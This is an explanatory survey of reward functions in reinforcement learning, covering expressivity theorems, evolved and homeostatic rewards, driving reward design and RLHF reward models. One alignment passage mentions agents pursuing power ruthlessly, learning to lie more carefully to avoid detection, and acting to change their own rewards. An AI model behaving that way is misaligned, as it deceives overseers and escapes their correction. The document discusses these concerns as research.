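The instruction "you should always be able to return to the start" is about what the agent could do, whereas a reward depends on what it does. A designer who knows a building can list the rooms whose doors lock behind the agent and penalise entering them, but a new building needs a new list. Skalse and Abate call tasks like this modal. They prove that every modal task has an ordinary reward function in any one environment, but that no single reward function works in all environments unless the task does not actually depend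 on the transitions. They also argue that making the list defeats the purpose of reinforcement learning, because it requires the knowledge of the environment that the agent was supposed to acquire.

*Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) describes an agent that should maximise its chance of reaching a goal without ever touching a bad state, for instance by bumping into a table. The short route always passes through a bad state for one step. The detour avoids that state, but with probability p the agent slips into a different bad state and stays there forever. The detour is the right choice whenever p is below 1, since the short route never succeeds.

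Suppose the reward for reaching the goal is 1, the penalty for each step in a bad state is r, and the discount factor γ is 0.8. The total discounted penalty for staying in a bad state forever is then 5r. If p, the probability that the detour traps the agent in a bad state, is 0.1, the expected penalty is 0.5r on the detour and r on the short route, and any r above 0.16 makes the agent take the detour. If p is 0.3, the expected penalty on the detour is 1.5r. Raising r then makes the detour worse relative to the short route, so no penalty can make the agent take the detour.

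A designer could penalise only the bad state on the short route and not the trap, and the agent would then take the detour at every p below 1. Littman and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that no reward function creates the right incentive. But the designer has to know which bad state is the trap, and the same reward would create the wrong incentive if the two swapped places. Littman and colleagues propose adding a memory of whether the agent has already touched a bad state. Reaching the goal then counts only if it has not, so the short route is worth nothing in any environment. They write such tasks in a logic with operators like "until" and translate them into a reward over the state enlarged with this memory.

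Enlarging the state also helps with the grid task, and it is the usual fix when temporal γ-indifference fails. But the agent then has more states to learn about, and someone must know what it needs to remember.

### Values that resist comparison

Memory does not help with completeness. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel et al.) raises the old problem in ethics of values that have no common measure. Happiness and justice may be like this, and so may a walk on the beach and a breakfast. Lacking a common measure is different from indifference. Someone indifferent between the walk and the breakfast should prefer a slightly better breakfast to the walk. If they don't, and they also don't prefer a slightly better walk to the breakfast, the two are not equal on a single scale.

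An agent has to choose between the walk and the breakfast whatever its designer thinks about measurement, but its choice doesn't show that the holder of the goal had ranked them. In the example of Alice and Bob, Alice may leave some policies unranked, and any reward function she writes will rank them anyway. This is harmless if she doesn't care about those cases, but if she thinks the options have no ranking, the reward function misrepresents her view.

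Hamidi and Deacon (2026), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, argue that completeness fails in biology too. They take an organism's ultimate goal to be persisting long enough to replicate. Evolution achieves this in countless ways, and there is no fact about whether grass or grasshoppers do it better. This argument is weaker than the one from ethics. Completeness applies to the preferences of a single holder, and being unable to rank grass against grasshoppers doesn't show that a grasshopper has gaps in its own preferences. They also describe survival as a threshold that an organism either meets or misses. But a threshold gives a complete ordering, because every outcome that meets it is better than every outcome that misses it, and the holder is indifferent between outcomes within each group.

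### Foraging within a risk budget

Hamidi and Deacon's case against independence is better. They accept that the reward hypothesis can accommodate many drives, because a fixed formula can combine hunger, thirst and temperature into one number, and the state can include any circumstances that change the weights. The difficulty comes from limits, because an animal that aims to gather food while keeping its risk below a set level is not trading food against risk at a fixed rate.

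Suppose an animal that forages all day gets one unit of food and has a 2% chance of meeting a predator, while staying at home brings neither. If its risk budget is 1%, foraging all day exceeds the budget, so foraging on half the days, chosen at random, is better. Now suppose a fair coin decides each morning whether the animal can go out at all.

| Strategy when it can go out | Food without coin | Risk without coin | Food with coin | Risk with coin |
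|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always forage | 1 | 2% | 0.5 | 1% |
| Forage half the time | 0.5 | 1% | 0.25 | 0.5% |

With the coin, both strategies are within budget and always foraging brings more food, so the preference has reversed. This violates independence, because the coin mixed the same chance of staying at home into both options, which should make no difference. Continuity fails as well. Foraging half the time is better than staying at home, which is better than always foraging, so continuity requires some mixture of the two foraging strategies to be exactly as good as staying at home. But any mixture that gives always foraging some chance is over budget and so worse than staying at home.

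No single reward reproduces this goal. If the reward is food minus some multiple of risk, a low multiple makes it best to forage every day and a high one makes it best never to forage. At the multiple in between, every strategy is equally good, so foraging half the time is never the only best strategy.

Bowling and colleagues recognise that constrained goals can break independence and continuity, but they think this counts against the goals. Before the coin lands, the best plan under the animal's goal is to always forage on heads. Once heads has come up, the best plan under the same goal is to forage half the time, though nothing has happened except the toss. Independence implies that the best way to continue should not depend on events that might have happened but didn't, and they find this principle much harder to give up. They compare the animal to people who prefer $110 in 101 days to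 $100 in 100 days, but who take the $100 when the hundredth day arrives.

How strong this reply is depends on what the limit is for. A city that caps the average accident rate of a taxi fleet may want to limit only the average, so that safe journeys can offset risky ones. An average is harder to justify for a single animal. Hamidi and Deacon argue from lethal limits on temperature and acidity, but death is an event in a history, so a reward function can penalize it heavily or end all further reward. The only kind of limit a reward function cannot express is a cap on expected risk, and they do not show that an animal's drives take that form.

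### Several objectives and risk

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, object to scalar reward more broadly. They dispute the claim that maximising reward produces intelligence. They argue that a single number cannot account for some aspects of biological and computational intelligence, and that reward should have several explicit components. They also argue that even if a scalar reward did produce intelligence, it would be inadequate for building AI that is aligned with people.

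The usual way to handle several objectives is to add them up with weights. A driverless taxi might be rewarded for each passenger delivered on time and penalised for energy use and risk. Skalse and Abate prove that if a single Markov reward ranks all policies as a multi-objective rule does, then some weighted sum of the original rewards does too. A single Markov reward therefore cannot express a rule that puts safety strictly first and uses punctuality only to break ties. Except in trivial cases, it also cannot express a rule that judges a policy by its worst objective, counts how many targets it meets, or maximises one objective once another has reached a minimum. The theorem resembles one that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955, in which a group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

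Vector rewards can therefore express more goals than scalar ones. Bowling and colleagues accept this, but note that the extra goals all break at least one axiom. It doesn't always matter that a scalar reward can't express them. For example, putting safety strictly first violates continuity, and a taxi that followed this rule would never leave the garage if leaving raised the risk at all. Its designer probably wants to give safety a very high weight instead, which a scalar reward can express. Someone also still has to choose between separate objectives when they conflict, though keeping them separate makes the choice visible.

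Reward functions also have trouble expressing attitudes to risk. Skalse and Abate compare a policy that reliably earns 5 with one that earns 11 half the time and otherwise nothing. The gamble has the higher expected return, 5.5, but many designers would prefer the safe policy. Economists model such caution by taking a concave function of the payoff, such as its logarithm, so that each additional unit adds less. Skalse and Abate show that a new reward function cannot build in the same caution if the discount factor is fixed and at least 0.5. Taking the logarithm of the return would keep all trajectories in the same order, but two reward functions that rank all conceivable trajectories in the same order can have returns that differ only in zero point and unit.

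Such caution is compatible with independence but conflicts with temporal γ-indifference, because how much one more unit matters depends on how much the agent has already earned. A variable discount removes the conflict in one special case. Let G be the undiscounted sum of rewards that are never negative, and let the holder's utility be 1 − e^(−αG), a standard concave function in which α sets the degree of caution. A transition with reward r then multiplies every later difference in utility by e^(−αr), whatever came before, so temporal γ-indifference holds with e^(−αr) as the discount. The new reward for the transition is 1 − e^(−αr). For other concave functions, the state would have to include the total earned so far.

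Some attitudes to risk violate independence. Abel and colleagues cite the paradox of the French economist Maurice Allais. In a well-known variant, many people prefer a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. The second pair is the first pair mixed with a 75% chance of nothing, so under independence the preference should not change. Bowling and colleagues answer such findings by distinguishing a person's goals from how the person pursues them. This distinction protects the hypothesis but makes it harder to test, since any choice that breaks an axiom could count as a mistake.

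In *Three Dogmas*, Abel and colleagues ask researchers to recognise that a goal written as a reward function must obey all five axioms, and to consider other ways of specifying goals, including constraints and logical formulas. They don't ask researchers to abandon reward, and they add that even preferences are only one language for describing goals. A goal that no reward function can express may still be learnable. Skalse and Abate list existing algorithms that rank objectives in strict order, respect constraints or avoid risk, and sketch one that would maximise any smooth function of several objectives.

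### Whose preferences

All these results assume that someone already holds a preference. Alice already has a task, and Abel and colleagues ask only whether she can convey it to Bob. The algorithm that constructs a reward takes the preference relation as its input. Bowling and colleagues prove their theorem first for an agent with its own goals and then for a designer with goals for the agent, using nearly the same mathematics. In the two-state world of the Bellman equations, one person may prefer time spent in A and another time spent in B. Both preferences can satisfy all five axioms, in which case the theorem guarantees a reward function for each.

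## Where reward comes from in animals and evolved agents

Animals also learn from rewards, but nobody wrote their reward functions for them. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues compare the reward in the equations to what psychologists call primary reward, such as the taste of food, which works from birth because evolution has wired it in. A sound that regularly comes before food can also become rewarding through learning, and such secondary rewards correspond to the value function. The question of where an animal's reward comes from is therefore about its primary rewards.

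### Scoring whole lifetimes

Singh and colleagues turned the evolutionary answer into an optimisation problem. They fix a learning agent, a set of candidate reward functions and a range of environments, each with a probability. A fitness function F gives a single number to a whole lifetime h, meaning everything that the agent observed and did. The optimal reward function is

r∗ = argmaxᵣ E_env E_h [ F(h) ]

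To evaluate a candidate r, one places the agent in an environment, lets it learn from r for a lifetime, and scores the result with F. The inner average E_h is over chance outcomes within one environment, and the outer average E_env is over environments. The candidate with the highest average score is r∗. The agent never receives F and learns only from r.

Over many lifetimes, selection finds a reward function that suits all the environments, and each agent uses it during its own lifetime to learn values that suit its particular environment. Singh and colleagues expected the reward function to capture facts that hold everywhere, such as the need for water, and the learned values to capture local facts, such as where the water is.

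The obvious candidate is a fitness-based reward, which gives one number for events that add to fitness and a lower number for everything else. If the set of candidates includes this reward, then r∗, the best reward in the set, can't do worse. Singh and colleagues ran two experiments to test whether another reward could do better.

The first, Hungry-Thirsty, takes place on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. The corners differ between environments but stay the same throughout a life. Eating ends hunger for one step. Drinking ends thirst, which then has a 10% chance of returning at each step. A thirsty agent cannot eat. Fitness is the number of steps without hunger in a life of 75,000 steps, so drinking adds nothing to it directly. The agents used Q-learning, and Singh and colleagues compared 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigned numbers between −1 and 1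 to the four combinations of hunger and thirst.

The best reward function gave −0.05 to an agent that was hungry and thirsty and −0.01 to one that was only hungry, a penalty of 0.04 for thirst. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one also penalized thirst, and fitness was highest when the penalty was 0.04. When the penalty was too large, agents drank a lot and ate too little.

In the other two cases, the best function oddly gave a bonus for thirst, with a reward of 1 for being fed and thirsty but only 0.5 for being fed and not thirsty. Singh and colleagues leave these cases out of the penalty because the agent is rarely fed. It can be fed and thirsty only if thirst returns just as it eats, so selection had little opportunity to correct that number.

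In the second experiment, Boxes, the food is inside two boxes in corners of the same grid. When the agent opens a box, the box stays half-open for one step, and the agent must eat during that step, before the food escapes. An open box has a 10% chance of closing at each step. The reward could depend on hunger and on the state of both boxes, which gave about 54,000 candidate reward functions. In one version, the agents lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes were empty for the first 10,000, so the agents could not gain fitness during the first half of their lives.

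In that version, the best reward function gave a hungry agent −0.01 when one box was half-open and −0.05 otherwise. Opening a box therefore reduced a hungry agent's penalty, so the agents practised it long before there was any food. When the food appeared, they began eating at nearly their full rate. Agents with the best fitness-based reward had received −0.01 at every step of the first half, whatever they did, so they only started learning to get food from the boxes at step 10,000.

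The agents with the best reward also learned to run back and forth between the boxes. An open box takes ten steps on average to close, and walking to the other box usually takes fewer. Agents with the fitness-based reward mostly waited beside one box.

These searches were much narrower than natural selection. Singh and colleagues chose the features that the reward could depend on, and they picked the candidate reward values for Boxes after some experience with that environment. The search could find a reward for opening boxes only because they had included the state of the boxes among those features. The experiments still show that selection for fitness alone can favour a reward for something that isn't part of the fitness measure.

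### Rewards that define and rewards that guide

Given unlimited time, an agent rewarded only for eating would also learn to drink, because drinking makes eating possible. The thirst penalty speeds up this learning. Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, explains the advantage by noting that a reward function normally has two purposes. It defines the task, by determining how well the agent has done, and it guides the agent's learning. A designer can use a different function for each purpose. In the evolutionary version, fitness defines the task and primary reward guides learning.

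The two functions can even disagree about what is good. In Sorg's Fish-or-Bait experiment, a designer values each worm that the agent eats at 0.04 and each fish at 1. Worms are easy to get. To catch a fish, the agent has to pick up a worm and carry it across the grid without eating it. Sorg searched for the best reward function for lives of different lengths:

| Length of life in steps | Reward for eating a worm | Reward for eating a fish |
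|---|---|---|
| Up to about 12,000 | slightly positive | zero |
| About 12,000 to 25,000 | strongly positive | strongly negative |
| 26,000 or more | strongly negative | strongly positive |

In the middle row, the agent has time to learn to fish but not enough time to benefit from it. The best reward keeps it away from fish, which reverses the designer's preference. In the last row, the penalty for worms stops the agent from eating its bait. When the reward was the designer's own values, even with the most helpful constant added, the agent needed a life of about 40,000 steps for fishing to be worthwhile. The switch also came later for agents that acted at random more often, since they were more likely to eat the worm on the way.

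A different reward helps only because the agent is limited. If designers could build any agent, they could build one that behaves optimally for their own reward, and no other reward could improve on that. Sorg tested this with an agent that plans a route to a worm at the end of one of three corridors. Planning eight steps ahead is always enough to reach the worm. An additional reward for actions not taken recently could help agents that planned fewer than eight steps ahead, but it didn't help those that planned eight or more.

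The gain can be very large when the agent has a wrong model of the world. Singh and colleagues used the same corridors but hid the worm until the agent stood on it. Each time the agent ate a worm, another appeared in a different corridor. The agent's model didn't record where the agent had already looked, so it kept predicting food where the agent had once found some. With a reward only for eating, the agent ate an average of 1.1 worms in 10,000 steps, while an agent that moved at random ate 60.5. The best reward function raised the average to 408.7. It gave a weight of 0.147 to eating and 0.989 to actions that the agent hadn't taken recently in its current situation. This made the agent search the corridors systematically, even though its model was still wrong.

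The economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels make a similar argument about people. Someone who fully understood the causal and statistical structure of the world would have the most descendants by valuing only descendants. For everyone else, it helps to value eating and sex for their own sake. Sorg also uses their example of the fear of snakes, which persists even after people hear that a particular snake is harmless. People sometimes misidentify snakes and may not survive to learn from the mistake, so fearing all snakes is safer.

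Sorg also suggests that a designer might reward a chess program for taking the opponent's queen, although Sutton and Barto advise against rewarding a program for taking pieces. Both views make sense if one distinguishes the designer's goal from the reward that helps the program learn. The goal is to win, but a program that cannot look ahead as far as checkmate may learn faster if it receives some reward sooner.

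### Curiosity and play

The agents in Boxes opened empty boxes for thousands of steps, much as animals play. Psychologists call behaviour intrinsically motivated when an animal does it for its own sake. The term dates from a 1950 paper by the psychologist Harry Harlow, who described rhesus monkeys that worked on mechanical puzzles for hours without any outside reward. This was hard to explain with Clark Hull's influential theory, in which all motivation comes from bodily needs such as hunger and thirst, or from things the animal has learned to associate with meeting them.

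*Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, by Barto, Singh and Lewis, and a paper by Singh and colleagues both conclude that evolution made exploration a primary reward because exploring helped animals reproduce. A follower of Hull could instead call it a secondary reward, which animals learn to enjoy because it has led to food. Barto, Singh and Lewis reply that children explore very soon after birth, when they have had little chance to learn this association. Singh and colleagues add that secondary rewards lose their power unless the primary reward keeps following them, whereas the chance to explore stays attractive without that reinforcement. Hungry rats will sometimes explore a new place instead of eating, and rats will cross an electrified grid to get to one.

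If so, intrinsic and extrinsic rewards differ only in how directly they contribute to fitness. Sex is more closely connected to reproduction than childhood play is, but both only make reproduction more likely. Calling food an extrinsic reward and play an intrinsic one means that food contributes more directly.

Engineers have built versions of curiosity since the early 1990s, when Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding an agent for improving its predictions. If the agent were rewarded for correct predictions instead, it could earn the reward by staring at a blank wall. Hamidi and Deacon object that adding curiosity to a machine only replaces one human-designed objective with another. Their objection is fair for machines but doesn't apply to monkeys, because nobody designed their curiosity.

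### Reward as a return to balance

The evolutionary account explains why animals might have certain primary rewards but not how a body would compute them. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, suggest that reward measures progress towards a healthy internal state. Let h₁, h₂ and so on be bodily quantities such as blood glucose and temperature, and let each have an ideal level, its setpoint hᵢ∗. The drive D is a measure of how far the body's state H is from the setpoints:

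D(H) = ( Σᵢ |hᵢ∗ − hᵢ|ⁿ )^(1/m)

The reward for an outcome is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

r = D(Hₜ) − D(Hₜ₊₁)

If n and m are both 2, D is the ordinary straight-line distance. Keramati and Gutkin instead take n > m > 1, which makes large deviations count for more. As an illustration, let n be 4 and m be 2, and suppose that an animal can lack energy, water or both:

| Energy deficit | Water deficit | Energy eaten | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
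|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 9 | 1 | 8 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 12.7 | 9.8 | 2.9 |

The same unit of food is worth 5 to a very hungry animal, 1 to a slightly hungry one and −1 to a full one. A larger meal is worth more as long as it doesn't exceed what the animal needs. The last row shows that thirst makes food less rewarding. Keramati and Gutkin chose the form of the drive to reproduce patterns like these, so the patterns are not independent evidence for it.

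Their main theorem is that an animal that maximises its discounted reward also minimises its discounted distance from the setpoints. To see why, write Dₜ for the drive at step t and add up the rewards:

Σ γᵗ (Dₜ − Dₜ₊₁) = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The animal can't change its starting drive, D₀, so it gets the most reward by making the sum in the last bracket as small as possible. If γ is 1, that term disappears. Over a finite period, the intermediate drives then cancel, and the total reward is the first drive minus the last. An animal that nearly starved on the way would earn as much reward as one that stayed healthy, if they ended in the same state.

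Keramati and Gutkin take this to explain why animals discount future rewards at all. Their explanation depends on defining reward as a change in drive. If the reward at each moment were −D instead, an animal with a finite life would have a reason to stay near its setpoints even without discounting. So the theorem shows that discounting is compatible with this kind of reward, but not that stability requires discounting.

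The theory better explains behaviour that anticipates a need. In one experiment, animals received a daily injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature, after a warning signal. Their temperature fell on the first day, but the drop gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day, the signal came without the alcohol and their temperature rose above normal, so the animals had learned to warm up in advance. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agent learned the same response because it kept the agent's temperature closer to its setpoint and was therefore more rewarding. A simple thermostat would react only after the temperature had changed.

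An animal that learned the value of a feeding place while hungry needs to value it less when full. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning in the basal ganglia* extends the theory to how the brain might make this adjustment.

Homeostasis can't easily account for every primary reward. Animals eat food that meets no apparent need, and they will work hard for electrical stimulation of the brain even when they lack nothing. Exploration is also hard to describe as a return to a setpoint. One could add a setpoint for novelty, but with additions like that the theory could fit almost any behavior.

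### What dopamine shows

The best-known evidence that brains do something like reinforcement learning concerns dopamine, a chemical that some nerve cells use to send signals. According to a widely held theory, brief changes in dopamine signal a prediction error like the one in Q-learning. Dopamine rises when an outcome is better than the animal predicted and falls when it is worse.

Dopamine also responds to bodily need. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (Duriez, Bergerot and colleagues, 2023) describes this in the case of salt. Rats normally avoid very salty water, but rats that lack sodium drink it eagerly, and its taste then produces a dopamine response. Blocking the sodium channels on the tongue removes this response. Duriez and colleagues simulated rats whose reward was the reduction in their sodium drive,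 and adjusted them until they chose between salts as real rats do. Like the real dopamine signals, the simulated prediction errors grew with deprivation and shrank as the rats had their fill.

Sodium-deprived rats like lithium chloride as much as sodium chloride, even though lithium doesn't replace sodium. Duriez and colleagues therefore base the reward on how much sodium the rat predicts from taste, not on how much reaches the body. Their simulated rats start with an innate prediction and improve it with experience, because real rats show a dopamine response the first time they receive salt. So even a primary reward may depend on an imperfect proxy for what the body needs.

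None of this settles where the reward comes from, because the brain needs a reward before it can compute a prediction error. In the simulations, Duriez and colleagues supplied the reward through the drive formula. Any other rule that gave the same rewards in these tests would have predicted the same dopamine signals. Even a perfect recording of the errors wouldn't explain why the sodium setpoint is where it is. Duriez and colleagues say that the vast majority of reinforcement learning theories don't address the bodily origins of primary reward, and that the role of dopamine is still under debate.

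The signal may not be a single number either. Hamidi and Deacon cite evidence that individual dopamine neurons carry errors about different features of an outcome, and that several independent pathways bring reward information from the body to the dopamine system.

### From setpoints to evolution

Hamidi and Deacon describe the search for the source of reward as a regress. Standard reinforcement learning takes the reward as given. Homeostatic theories derive it from setpoints and rely on evolution to explain the setpoints. Hamidi and Deacon don't think the regress can stop at evolution. Evolution has no purposes, so the animal can't be pursuing evolution's goals. Natural selection also needs organisms that already maintain and copy themselves, so it can't explain how the first ones arose.

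Hamidi and Deacon look for the end of the regress in thermodynamics. A candle flame keeps its shape only by burning the wax it depends on, so it brings about its own end. They contrast it with the autogen, a simple theoretical system that combines two chemical processes. In one, molecules speed up one another's production, and in the other, molecules assemble into a container. Each process would exhaust itself if left alone. When they are combined, the reactions supply material for the container, and the container encloses the reactions and keeps them from continuing unchecked. The system can also repair itself after damage. Hamidi and Deacon argue that such a system acts on its own behalf, since it can succeed or fail at persisting and its own activity maintains the conditions for its survival.

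Each step in this regress, as far back as evolution, is a cause rather than a goal. Animals that disliked thirst left more descendants, who inherited the dislike. This explains the reward without assuming that anyone or anything aimed for it. The optimal reward experiments do include a fitness function to maximise, but Singh and colleagues wrote that function, whereas fitness in nature is a summary of which organisms left descendants.

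The autogen is a harder case than a flame because its activity restores the arrangement that makes the activity possible. But one could describe all of this chemistry without calling persistence a success or falling apart a failure. Hamidi and Deacon would reply that the system sets this standard for itself by working to persist, and readers who find that convincing will think the regress ends in a goal.

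Even then, it wouldn't have to be the animal's goal. The agents in Hungry-Thirsty did best with a reward that differed from fitness, and people who use contraception enjoy sex without having descendants, without being mistaken about their own rewards. Hamidi and Deacon say that they haven't shown how an autogenic process would start Darwinian selection in a brain, and that their minimal notion of agency is necessary but not sufficient for a theory of human agency.

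### Social instincts as an existence proof

Evolved rewards also matter to researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Some of them fear that a capable agent trained by reinforcement learning will pursue power ruthlessly. One reply to part of this worry is that people also learn from rewards, yet many are kind to their friends and follow moral norms when nobody is watching. Human social instincts would then show that at least one reward function can produce an agent that isn't ruthless.

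The argument comes with a conjecture that human social rewards seem to depend on thoughts as well as on actions and their results. Someone who realises an hour later that a confusing remark was a compliment feels pleased, although nothing outside them has changed. People also feel proud when they imagine how their friends would see them, and they suffer when they believe that a distant friend is in pain. Most reward functions in engineering depend only on what the agent does and what happens as a result. A penalty for lying is then in practice a penalty for getting caught, and the agent may learn to lie more carefully.

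According to the conjecture, this happens because part of the brain learns to recognise situations that resemble the innate triggers of a reward, and signals the reward system when they occur. Genes can build a detector for the sight of a large spider, but not for knowing that one is behind the sofa. If only the sight were unpleasant, people could avoid the unpleasantness by closing their eyes instead of getting away from the spider.

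There are several reasons to doubt this argument. The existence proof is for a reward function combined with a human brain and a childhood among other people, most of whom are about equally powerful and can push back. In the Fish-or-Bait experiment, the best reward for an agent reversed when only the length of its life changed, so a reward function that works in people might fail in a machine with different abilities. The instincts are also less benign than the argument requires. The wish for approval can make it enjoyable to mock outsiders, and some people with much the same instincts are ruthless. Nobody has yet turned the conjecture into a working reward function, and a machine version might learn sympathy for other AI systems but not for people.

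People sometimes act against what their reward function would favour because they have learned to value something else. Many avoid an addictive drug because they know how rewarding it would be, and some people with an opioid addiction take naltrexone, a medicine that blocks the effect of opioids. These choices are usually good for the person, but a designer who copied human rewards into a machine would have to expect that the machine might also learn to value something else and act to change its own rewards.

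## Where reward comes from in engineered systems

Robots and chess programs did not evolve by natural selection, so their rewards must come from somewhere else. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (Luo, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of reinforcement learning environments, counts the reward function as part of the task, not the environment. The same maze can therefore be used for many tasks, such as finding the exit, patrolling the corridors or avoiding traps.

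Mathewson says that reward comes from humans. This is plainly true when a programmer writes the reward by hand, but less obvious when people only compare outputs, when a program checks the answer, or when a language model writes the reward code.

### Rewards written by hand

AlphaGo's reward for winning came almost ready-made, because the people who settled the rules of Go had long ago decided what counts as a win. Its developers still had to choose to reward only winning. A win by half a point earns as much as a win by fifty, and a developer who wanted an instructive opponent for beginners would need a different reward.

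OpenAI found the official result less useful as a reward when it trained agents to play Dota 2, a video game for two teams of five. In one experiment, an agent received a reward only for winning and a penalty only for losing. According to the report that Mathewson quotes, this agent trained an order of magnitude slower than the main one and levelled off for a time. The main agent's reward was a weighted sum of signals from the game. Dota experts chose the signals and weights at the start of the project, partly by how important they thought each signal was, and the team adjusted them only a handful of times. A sum like this speeds up learning, but it may score one strategy above another that is more likely to win.

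The designers of Sony AI's agent for the racing game Gran Turismo, which beat champion drivers, revised its reward as they watched its behaviour. They rewarded progress around the track and penalised leaving it, hitting a wall or losing traction. When an opponent was fast enough, the agent learned to follow it, which earned plenty of reward for progress without risking a collision. The designers then added a reward for passing. They also had to turn racing's important but vague rules of sportsmanship into numbers.

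Ordinary driving has no official result on which to base a reward. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* lists what a reward might have to cover, including progress, collisions, traffic law, fuel, wear on the car, the passengers' experience and the effects on everyone outside the car. Passengers, manufacturers, regulators and pedestrians may weigh these differently. The paper's review found no research on how to measure how well a reward function serves such a group.

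"Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving" examined 19 papers and judged that 13 rewarded a way of driving as well as its results. Some rewarded staying near the centre of the lane or steering straight. One penalised changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an erratic driver.

The reviewers also compared two imaginary trips. In one, the car drives normally until it crashes halfway to its destination. In the other, it never leaves its parking space. Nine of the reward functions allowed this comparison, and seven of them gave the crash a higher return. This can happen if a reward function gives reward for every metre of progress, because a modest crash penalty doesn't cancel the reward from half a trip.

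A stricter test asks how often a car may crash before it would do better to stay parked. Suppose a successful trip of 10 km has a return of 10, a crash halfway has a return of −90, and staying parked has a return of 0. If p is the probability of success, driving and parking are equally good when

10p − 90(1 − p) = 0

which gives p = 0.9. That is nine full trips and one half trip per crash, or 95 km. Under this reward function, any car that crashes less often than once in 95 km should drive. To raise the figure to 100,000 km, the designer would have to give a crash a return of about −100,000.

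Even the strictest of the nine reward functions would allow a car to crash 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States, by the reviewers' rough estimate. One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply. A designer might keep the crash penalty low because an agent that drives badly can avoid a large penalty by never moving. The reviewers suggest starting from a better policy, or raising the penalty as the agent improves until it is suitable for real roads.

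### What experts do with four numbers

Some of these errors may come from the complexity of driving. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues studied the same practice in a much simpler setting, a version of the Hungry-Thirsty grid world from the evolutionary experiments. They first surveyed 24 practitioners, 92% of whom had designed their latest reward function by trial and error.

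Booth and colleagues then gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, most of them PhD students, an hour to produce an agent that would stay fed for as many steps as possible. Each participant chose an algorithm and its settings, and assigned a reward to each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst. Of the 30 reward functions, 25 made a correct policy optimal when the food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 did when they were in opposite corners.

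One participant gave a reward of 1 for being fed and not thirsty, 0.3 for hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for fed but thirsty, and −1 for both hungry and thirsty. The best policy under these rewards is to stay at the water and drink forever, even though the ranking of the four conditions looks sensible. An agent at the water receives 0.3 at nearly every step, while an agent that walks to the food may become thirsty on the way and receive −1 per step. At some point, 83% of participants ranked the conditions like this, and only 30% remarked that rewards add up over time.

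Shaping was unnecessary here because every available algorithm could learn from a reward of 1 for being fed and 0 otherwise. Even so, 97% of participants added rewards for something else.

Booth and colleagues also trained Q-learning agents on 5,196 reward functions and ranked the functions by how long the agents stayed fed. The rankings with discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.07, where 1 would mean an identical order. So choosing a reward function by trial and error can fit it to an algorithm's settings as well as to the algorithm.

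The participants seem to have made this mistake too. Twenty-two of them tried several reward functions and submitted one that worked in the easier layouts. Of these, 15 had earlier tried another that did much better than their submission with at least one of three standard algorithms. Booth and colleagues call this overfitting, though their definition would also cover a participant who had simply picked a poor candidate.

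Designers have few tools for catching such errors. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no comprehensive framework for validating a driving reward, other than eight manual checks in the earlier driving review. Some of these are impractical because nobody can verify by hand, for example, that a reward function never encourages undesired behaviour on the road. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues proposed a metric of reward alignment for practitioners.

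### Reward models trained on comparisons

Someone who can't write a formula for a good summary can often tell which of two summaries is better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback uses such judgements to train language models. As Mathewson describes it, people rank several outputs from best to worst, and developers train a reward model on the rankings. The reward model then scores new outputs, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to raise the scores.

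A ranking contains no numbers, so the developers need a rule that connects it to rewards. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two outputs, the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Only the difference between the two rewards matters:

| r(A) − r(B) | Chance that a person prefers A |
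|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 88% |
| 3 | 95% |

Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The usual loss for each comparison is −log P, where P is the probability the model gave to the person's choice. If the model's reward for A is 1 higher than its reward for B and the person chose A, the loss is 0.31. If the person chose B, the loss is 1.31, and training changes the rewards more, moving them closer together.

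The formula doesn't distinguish uncertainty from disagreement. A reward difference of 1 might mean that every judge leans slightly towards A, or that 73 judges in 100 are sure A is better and the other 27 are just as sure it is worse. Someone has to decide whether the minority's view should do more than narrow the gap in reward, because the comparisons don't settle that.

Disagreement among judges can even leave no ranking to learn. Suppose a third of the judges rank three answers A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Each judge satisfies the transitivity axiom, but the group violates it, because two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. To match these proportions, r(A) must exceed r(B) by about 0.69, r(B) must exceed r(C) by the same amount, and r(C) must exceed r(A) by the same amount. This is impossible, since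 r(A) would have to exceed itself by about 2.08. The best fit gives all three answers the same reward and predicts an even split for every pair.

The zero point is also arbitrary, because adding 5 to every reward leaves the differences between rewards unchanged. This is harmless when each output gets a single reward. It matters when people compare clips of equal length from a task the agent can prolong, for example by wandering in a maze. A constant added to every step's reward cancels out of each comparison, but it can determine whether the agent should finish quickly or never finish.

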